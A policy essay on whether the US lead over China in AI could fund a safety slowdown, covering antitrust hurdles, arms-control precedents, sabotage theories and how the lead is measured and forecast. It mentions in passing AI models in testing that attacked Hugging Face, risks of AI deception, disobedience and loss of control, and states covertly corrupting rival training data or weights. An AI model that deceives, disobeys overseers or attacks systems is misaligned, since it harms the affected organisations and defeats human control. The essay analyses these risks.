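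A month of safety work is worth far more to the same person if they think that losing control of AI would be a comparable disaster. So officials' willingness to use a lead for safety depends heavily on how they rank the two disasters, and a longer lead does not change the ranking. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has made his ranking clear for military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

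The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was less consistent in the days after Amodei's September essay. On 13 September he told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026)). Two days later he said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, but that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). A voluntary slowdown would shorten the lead as much as an equal one ordered by Congress. Johnson may expect companies to choose something much milder than a moratorium, but if he doesn't, his objection is to the law rather than to losing the lead.

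Trump rejected the slowdown while saying the US was ahead. None of these officials named a lead that would change his mind.

Some of the talk of a race with China serves interests that have little to do with the size of the US lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this talk back to 2017 and shows technology companies using it to ask for lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. Mark Zuckerberg used it before the Senate in 2018 to argue against restricting facial recognition. One China specialist told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it through. If so, the argument would be just as useful if the US had a two-year lead.

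### The country's lead and the company's lead

Even if the government were content with the US lead, the companies that build the models would be the ones that had to slow down, and each company measures itself against its nearest rival.

Suppose a company is one month ahead of its closest American competitor, and America is seven months ahead of China. If the company slows down alone, it can delay by only one month before the competitor overtakes it, and this would still be true if the national lead grew to 24 months. If all the American companies slowed down equally, their order would not change, and they could delay by the whole national lead before China overtook them.

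The one-month figure is made up, but the gaps between American companies do seem to be short. When Kimi K3 came out in July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above it on that index. By September, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had also overtaken it. Arbel and Tokson describe companies changing places on the leaderboards every month. A lot of money is also at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially over the summer to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, and Anthropic expected its sale to take place in mid-October, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

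Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputes that competition makes companies careless. He argues that they have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That is reasonable for faults customers can see, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so customers could not have avoided them by choosing another company's product.

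*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. An endorsement requires little of a company, and Ma Jihua expects every company to want the others to slow down while it keeps going. Some companies have paused parts of their work, but so far each has done so alone and briefly.

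A wide national lead could still help a little inside a company. Arbel and Tokson think the race with China either puts real pressure on developers or gives them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A wider lead would relieve that pressure or take away that excuse, but the company's American competitors would still be a month behind.

### A threshold fixed in advance by law

One reply to Qian is to have Congress set the required lead before the next alarming Chinese release. A law could, for example, cap the compute that companies use for research whenever the US lead exceeds 12 months, and lift the cap if the lead falls below eight. The gap between the two thresholds would keep the cap from switching on and off with every new model, and averaging the lead over several months would limit the effect of a surprise like Kimi K3. Politicians would have to argue about the right lead only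 once, and they could not raise the thresholds later without a public vote.

Few people, if any, seem to have drafted a law capping the lead, and it would be difficult to write well. Because the usual measures of the lead count released models, an American company might escape the cap by holding back its best one. Chinese developers could hide their best models to make the lead look longer and keep the Americans slow. An official body with access to unreleased American models could deal with the first problem, but it would have to rely on intelligence to estimate what Chinese developers were hiding. Congress could also repeal the law as soon as it became inconvenient.

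A law requiring a slowdown would have to pass Congress. Johnson said in September that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety and should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He does favour independent auditors and more transparency.

Other writers think the lead is already long enough to allow some rules. *Regulate or compete*, an older essay on the LessWrong forum, concludes that America's lead and the risks of AI together justify guardrails, even if they stifle some innovation. ChinaTalk argues that the US could regulate without an agreement with China, because a slowdown would shrink its lead less than people assume. Neither gives a minimum lead for its advice to hold, so they do not answer Qian's question either.

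### Slowing down together

Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, answers the third objection, because the companies can use the national lead to slow down only if they do so together. mtslive's *America First* goes further and suggests that coordination among American developers might slow frontier AI development everywhere while preserving the US lead, since Chinese developers learn so much from American models. mtslive admits that this is speculation without much evidence.

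The obstacle is competition law. The Sherman Act forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections for joint research would cover it only in part. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks are now evidence in a lawsuit, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, which they say could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A US waiver would not cover Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one,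 according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about speed when they could have agreed on common safety tests and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful. But the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. A joint AI safety standard could likewise become a limit that companies agree not to exceed.

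The Trump administration does not want to help with a slowdown. Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September that Congress should not exempt AI companies from liability (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He seems to have confused such an exemption with Amodei's request for permission to talk to competitors. At the same hearing, he said the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI and warned against letting the large developers capture their regulators (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

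Sacks said in September that Anthropic and OpenAI formed a duopoly and could slow down without any waiver (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In June he had said that every month counted. US law generally allows rivals to make the same choice independently, so he has a legal point. But each company would have to slow down without a promise from the other, and with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI close behind. The writer Alberto doubts that those three can catch up. If he is right, two companies watching each other might manage to slow down, especially once outside evaluators work inside both.

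The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September asks for monitoring, an internal verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no enforcement mechanism, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. None of the four measures limits how fast a company develops AI. AI Central also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, regards the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors. Like Sacks's talk of a duopoly and Bessent's of regulatory capture, his objection is about market power, so it would be just as strong if China were three years behind.

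## The case for restraint between near-equals

If a wide lead would not produce a slowdown, a narrow one might, provided both countries slow down together. A country far behind has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it there, and a country far ahead expects to win without a treaty. When two countries are almost level, either could lose the race, so both stand to gain from a limit. Hardly anyone has made this argument for AI at length, and the best evidence for it comes from the Cold War.

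### What a treaty would cost each side

How much advantage the US gives up under a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that neither will train a model more capable than today's best American one. If the US leads by seven months, Chinese developers reach that limit in about seven months, and the US loses seven months of advantage. If it leads by 24 months, it loses two years of advantage under the same treaty, and would want a great deal in return.

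If the two governments instead agree on a speed limit, and both develop AI at half their normal speed, the gap in capability stays the same. But China then needs 14 months to make progress that would have taken seven, or four years if it started 24 months behind. A government that expects to catch up soon would not want to sign that. One side loses under either treaty, but it loses less when the gap is narrow. The benefit, a lower risk that somebody loses control of AI, does not shrink as the gap narrows.

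The weaker side does not always refuse limits, because they should appeal to a country that is behind. According to an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank with hawkish views on arms control, China wants international limits on AI partly because it knows it is behind in several critical areas, and it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules.

Any treaty also needs some trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the common view that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They think a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is so dangerous that a state would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, one side's payoffs are:

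| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice in every case and contradicts their text. With the corrected numbers, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one in nine. This is why they think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect.

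Unequal countries would need more trust than near-equals. If a country far ahead expects to win, and so values racing at 8 whatever its rival does, it must be more than 80% sure that the rival will hold back before it does so itself. If a country far behind values mutual restraint at only 3, because it would stay behind, it must be more than 50% sure. These extra figures are invented, and a leader that greatly feared losing control of its own AI would value racing at much less than 8. But in this example near-equals need less trust to hold back, and that advantage does not depend on goodwill.

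### The nuclear record

The US and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons when the US had a monopoly, when it was well ahead, and when the two were roughly equal.

In 1946 only the US had the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, relied on openness and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June (speech quoted in Williams 2005), added penalties that Moscow could not veto. Inspections would come first, and the US would give up its bombs later. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong essay, calls this a "pinky promise". The Soviets demanded changes, and negotiations continued until they tested their own bomb in 1949.

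The failure of the Baruch Plan fits the parity argument, since Moscow would have had to stop its programme while Washington kept its weapons. But other causes might have been enough on their own. Stalin's bomb project was already under way, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a closed country. Washington may not have been fully committed to the plan either. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 and found that support for such radical schemes can be "tenuous and cynical".

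One part of the history also doesn't fit this argument well, because a country with a monopoly offered to give it up, though only on its own terms. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* attributes such radical proposals to an extremely disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. On this account, those shocks mattered more than the balance of power.

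The test ban of 1963 fits the argument even less well. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water when the US had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments less than a year earlier, and the public feared radioactive fallout. Each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so they left those tests out.

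Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the 1963 test ban would prolong America's technological superiority. A leader may therefore sign a limit because it protects its lead, while a follower may sign one that leaves it room to catch up. The test ban left plenty of room, since the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground. A ban on a few dangerous uses of AI, the kind of agreement Amodei considers most feasible, might similarly be kept by both sides while the race continues.

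The strongest evidence for the parity argument is SALT I, the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In 1964, when the US was well ahead, it proposed a freeze on both sides' strategic missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later, at rough parity, the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years and signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Their forces still differed, as the Soviet Union had more missiles and the US had more warheads and bombers.

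Other things also changed between 1964 and 1972. Spy satellites improved, which made launchers easier to count, and the earlier offer had come with inspections that Moscow disliked. President Nixon wanted a successful summit in an election year, and many in Congress doubted that missile defence was worth the money. His visit to Beijing in February 1972 also gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it involves the same two rivals considering a similar freeze under different balances of power.

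Parity brought only limited restraint. The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both arsenals kept growing. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on AI, concedes that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but credits them with preparing the way for later treaties that did more. The Soviet Union had also reached parity by spending those eight years building missiles as fast as it could. Waiting for parity in AI would mean accepting a similar race first.

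### How pacing looks from Beijing

A leader's call for restraint can look to a follower like an attempt to hold it down. Amodei's September essay asked for a slower pace along with tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Two days later, when asked about the American talk of slowing down, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

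Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, collected harsher comments. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans always assume other countries will do to the US what the US would do to them.

Chinese officials had objected to parts of the programme before Amodei combined them with pacing. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry called American complaints about distillation further proof of a "pursuit of technological hegemony" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise see Washington's debate over chip sales as an argument about how best to stay dominant and keep China from catching up.

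Yet some official bodies in China worry about the same dangers as Amodei. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a warning from TC260, which sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. TC260 sees a trend towards recursive self-improvement, asks whether AI might develop beyond human control, and lists deception and disobedience among the risks. Beijing therefore seems to object mostly to the terms of a slowdown. A plan that slows both countries and also cuts China's supply of chips would need China's approval while making it harder for China to catch up.

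Chinese state media would probably call almost any American proposal containment, so these comments are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. The American stance may matter as much as the size of the lead. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the US to stay ahead while reassuring Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Communist Party's rule. They think reassurance would give Chinese leaders room for precautions. Leaders who saw American AI as a threat to the Party's survival might instead cut corners on safety, gather the industry around one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

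### Sabotage as an answer to a rival's lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no superpower will let a rival monopolise superintelligence, because everyone else would be at the rival's mercy if it succeeded and might die if it lost control of its AI. They expect a state that saw this coming to sabotage the project. It could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training data or model weights, then attack cooling and power systems, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Because training runs are unpredictable anyway, the victim of the quieter attacks might not know that anyone had interfered.

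*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states are already in a standoff in which neither can make a bid for AI dominance without fear of attack. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and recommends preserving it, as the ABM Treaty once kept both sides vulnerable to nuclear attack. Each side would agree not to fortify its data centres, so that both remained open to attack.

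A lead may become dangerous to the leader when it is wide enough to look like the start of a monopoly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, adds in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that neither side will know exactly how close the other is. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. An attack would then be most likely during the months that Anthropic hopes to gain for democracies.

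But governments may not react this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a large programme, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless research. They expect the danger to be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The historical precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues mention also gives their argument little support, because the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked.

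It also matters whether Beijing believes in decisive superiority. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology researcher at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China mostly wants good-enough AI in as much of its industry as possible, and that only one or two Chinese developers share Silicon Valley's fixation on human-level AI. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to sabotage an American lead or to make large concessions for a treaty.

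The sabotage theory only partly supports the case for a treaty between equals. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and they think a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They expect fear of sabotage to restrain both sides, and they expect each side to accept inspections later to avoid being attacked by mistake.

### Why a race for dominance undermines itself

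Katzke and Futerman use the same fear to argue against racing. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They find only three situations in which the US could race without a serious risk of war.

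If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, the US would have no need to race against it. If the US tried to hide its project, its data centres, energy use and supply chains would give it away. China might prefer racing to attacking if it thought it could win, but only in a very close race, in which both sides would put nearly everything into speed and lose the time for safety that justified racing in the first place. In this model, a lead long enough for the US to take care is also long enough to provoke an attack.

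Spying poses a similar problem. The US loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the results, but if security is good enough to stop them, Beijing has to consider force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This is weak evidence, since a war game only shows what its players think states would do.

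Winning the AI race would also be dangerous. To gain a decisive advantage over every other military and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. Whoever did control it would be as dominant at home as abroad, so a victory meant to protect democracy could make a coup easier.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works against people who expect total dominance. They say that if AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up and no one would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who wants a year's lead as a cushion, and does not expect to disarm China with it, could accept their whole paper. Amodei has sometimes sounded like this, but his comparison of marines with medieval swordsmen puts him closer to the people Katzke and Futerman criticise.

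### Whether near-equals would bargain or race

Washington's reaction to DeepSeek suggests that a narrow gap can make governments race harder. According to Lawfare, the prevailing logic after the R1 release was that the US had seemed comfortably ahead, DeepSeek had shown that China could at least match the best American models, and the government therefore had to make sure America won. Amodei cited DeepSeek as a reason to cut China's access to chips further, and few people concluded that it was time to negotiate.

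In the payoff table, if winning the race alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice however much the two sides trusted each other. Two countries that are nearly level may each think that a little more effort would win the race. They bargain only if they also believe that winning is likely to destroy the winner or start a war. So the argument depends on shared fear at least as much as on the size of the gap. The two governments talked in 2024, when the US lead was near its longest, and again in 2026, when it was about half that.

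Near-equality might not last through an intelligence explosion. Two countries that were level in January could be far apart by March, so a treaty between equals would have to be in force before the explosion began.

Both sides also have to agree that they are equal. Soviet and American negotiators could count launchers from satellite photographs, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, so each side may think it is winning. Qi, for instance, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the overall performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. The countries look nearly tied by that measure, but not when the gap is described as a seven-month lead.

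### Checking limits on AI

Enforcement faces the same difficulty. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating without seeing so much that they learn military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that a treaty is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. Unlike missiles, AI in general does not meet these conditions.

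Katzke and Futerman think satellites could detect a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less compute. Satellites might be enough to enforce a ban on giant new projects. Pacing would be harder to enforce, because satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and the chips that serve customers also run research. A cap on research, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would require checks inside the data centre.

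How reliable the checks must be depends on how likely a state thinks it is to lose control of its own AI. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If the US considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds the superintelligence. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the US would be safer holding back. A government that saw only a 1% risk of losing control would need to be nearly certain that China would not build one before it held back.

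Brundage and Werner suggest tracking compute, and point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day reveal only whether a site was breaking the rules. They call the idea speculative.

### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic's *2028* takes the opposite view, that engagement with China is most likely to be productive when the US has a large capabilities advantage, and that a lead is a prerequisite for good terms with authoritarian states. The company also supports talks with Chinese AI experts. A leader can offer access to chips or models in exchange for restraint, and it can do without a deal. The test ban is the nearest nuclear precedent, since the US signed it while ahead and expected to stay ahead.

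But Anthropic's reasoning is mainly about American influence over Chinese safety, and it does not explain why China would accept a treaty that left it one or two years behind. The US proposed the Baruch Plan when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by finishing its own bomb. Amodei also wants the US to secure its lead before a slowdown. The main way to do that is through chip controls, which are also one of the main reasons Chinese commentators give for distrusting American talk of a slowdown.

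## How large the lead is and how its future size is forecast

Any plan to use part of the American lead for safety needs an estimate of how long the lead is. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to a year. Some differ because they were made just before or just after a strong Chinese release. Others differ because they rely on different tests or convert test scores into months differently.

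### How Epoch AI counts the months

The usual reference point for the US lead over China is Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023, and ChinaTalk finds that most other estimates are close to it. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and measures the time since the best American score was last no higher. It includes only models that had their country's highest score when they came out, and excludes the first such model from each country because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

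At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese models in its table scored a little over 145. No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was released in April and scored almost 147, so the lead was about eight and a half months. The strongest American model by then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.

The daily figure for the US lead grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. Between 2023 and 2025 it ranged from four to 14 months. Two people who apply the method correctly a few weeks apart can therefore get answers that differ by months.

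Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2, so the model could have been anywhere from level with the best American models of December 2025 to about a year behind them. Most intervals are narrower, and the one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is about four points wide. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so four points equal three or four months of progress, which is half the average lead.

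Converting points to months adds uncertainty. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare open-weight models with closed ones for Epoch AI. Since nearly all leading Chinese models have been open and the best American ones closed, their comparison is a rough check on the gap between the two countries. They find an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average score gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. Part of the difference may come from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, because a generous rule counts an open model that scores slightly below an older closed one as its equal.

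### Why other estimates differ

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in an April evaluation. It used a statistical model similar to Epoch AI's and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on those two. V4 Pro performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

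On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. This result probably owes more to DeepSeek's choice of tests than to inflated scores, since CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind on tests that DeepSeek had left out. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a statistical study of the US–China gap, found that developers' self-reported scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones. It found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in this respect, so ordinary exaggeration would not make one country look closer to the other.

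Estimates of the US lead differed most after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the US frontier on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a provisional score that the blogger calculated. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both strengths of Kimi K3, make up 58% of the first index. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for difficult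 tests, including hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 trailed an American model that was already seven months old.

The gap was also wide in hacking, the skill behind the Hugging Face attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months from these results, and Kimi K3's overall score was based on the Chrome test alone. An earlier British estimate put open models in general four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025 (The Decoder).

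In June 2026, a month before Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months, a range that includes both Epoch AI's average and CAISI's estimate of eight months. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of three to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

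| Estimate | When | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Index combining many tests |
| CAISI | April 2026 | 8 | Tests in five areas, two of them not public |
| DeepSeek's own tests, per CAISI | April 2026 | 2 | Tests chosen by the developer |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6 to 9 | Public statement |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Mostly agent tasks and programming |
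| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Provisional score |
| Khanna | August 2026 | 3 to 6 | Letter to the Commerce Department |

The estimates of under three months all come from tests that the developer chose or from an index weighted towards things Chinese models do well. Estimates from broader evaluations mostly fall between four and nine months, so the longest is still about twice the shortest.

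### Why a small score gap can be many months

On 5 October 2026, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, a record low, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

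The 3% is the difference between two scores. Converting it to a lag in months requires the date when an American model first scored 81.1, and the length of the lag depends on how quickly scores were rising at the time. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index was less than 6% below the best American one, and the lag was eight and a half months.

Percentage gaps also shrink when a test is too easy for both models. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model CAISI tested, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's on any task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. With the same difference in ability, if V4 Pro solves an easier task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about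 99.7% of the time, a gap of less than three percentage points.

CAISI's results follow this pattern. The two models scored within three points of each other on each of three mathematics contests, but 34 points apart on rewriting software in another programming language and 39 points apart on hacking. An average weighted mostly toward mathematics would have shown them nearly tied.

The fall from 15% to 3% may show that Chinese developers are catching up, that LiveBench is getting too easy for the best models, or both. Lea warned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. In late November the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models had come out since Lea's report, and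 Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that set Chinese models back slightly.

### Models that outsiders have not tested

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and selected partners got it on 7 April. An outsider measuring the lead in March would have missed it. Adding ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for such delays would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to nine.

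The blogger thinks American companies were holding back their strongest models in July, partly because they were unsure what the law would let them release, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. By September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place, according to The Korea Times. That fits the blogger's explanation, although developers may have finished some of those models after July.

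The hidden part of the lead changes over time, so adding a fixed two months to the measured lead is risky. Longer safety testing increases the hidden part. Chinese companies can also hold models back, and Anthropic sees them moving from open releases toward keeping their best models proprietary. If a Chinese company stopped rushing its models out, the true lead could be shorter than the measured one, and outside testers could not tell.

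### Forecasts of the future lead

The best-known forecast, Anthropic's *2028*, predicts a US lead of 12 to 24 months if governments curb distillation and close the gaps in export controls, including smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment. China would then not match American systems released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If governments do not act, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind.

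Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. They imply that each doubling of a compute advantage adds a little over three months of lead. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is about three and a half doublings, or a lead of roughly 11 months if Chinese developers gain nothing from copying American models, so the bottom of Anthropic's range is plausible under strict policies. A 24-month lead would need a compute advantage of about 170 to one, unless something else widened the gap. Anthropic expects AI that helps build its successors to widen it, because extra compute would then bring faster research as well as bigger models. Nobody has yet measured how strong that effect is.

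The AI Futures Project derives its forecast of three to six months from compute. It estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expects little change through 2027. With most of China's chips in one project and American chips still scattered among companies, the leading American project would have 1.5 to two times the compute of the Chinese one. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that would give it a lead of only two or three months. *Why America Wins* gives no formula for converting compute to months, so it is unclear where the rest of the forecast lead comes from.

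The AI Futures Project deliberately chose assumptions that favour China. In its forecast, the US enforces chip controls badly, and China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026 and nearly finishes by 2027. If either assumption is wrong, the US lead should be longer. The second already looks doubtful, because in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence described a Chinese market of more than 1,100 language models in a price war, with no sign of a single national project. Beyond 2028, the forecast depends on how well the US enforces chip controls. The project expects a slight US lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if controls are weak, and a strong lead to last until 2035 or later if they are strong.

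scaling01 uses no assumptions about policy and simply extends past scores. On Epoch AI's index, the trend line for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. The confidence band runs from about nine months to 14. Lines for the two fastest-rising Chinese companies reach it around the end of December 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, the Chinese trend overtakes the American one in late 2027. Trend lines cannot allow for new chip controls or a sudden breakthrough, and here the choice of index decides whether China catches up at all.

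The blogger scaling01 extends the trend line to estimate how long China will take to reach today's American level, which is what someone planning a pause would need to know. When Kimi K3 came out, it was about five months behind by Epoch AI's way of counting. On the trend line, however, Chinese developers needed almost eight more months to match Mythos Preview, because it had moved the frontier so far ahead. A planner who used the five-month lead to judge how long the US could pause before China caught up would have been too cautious by nearly three months.

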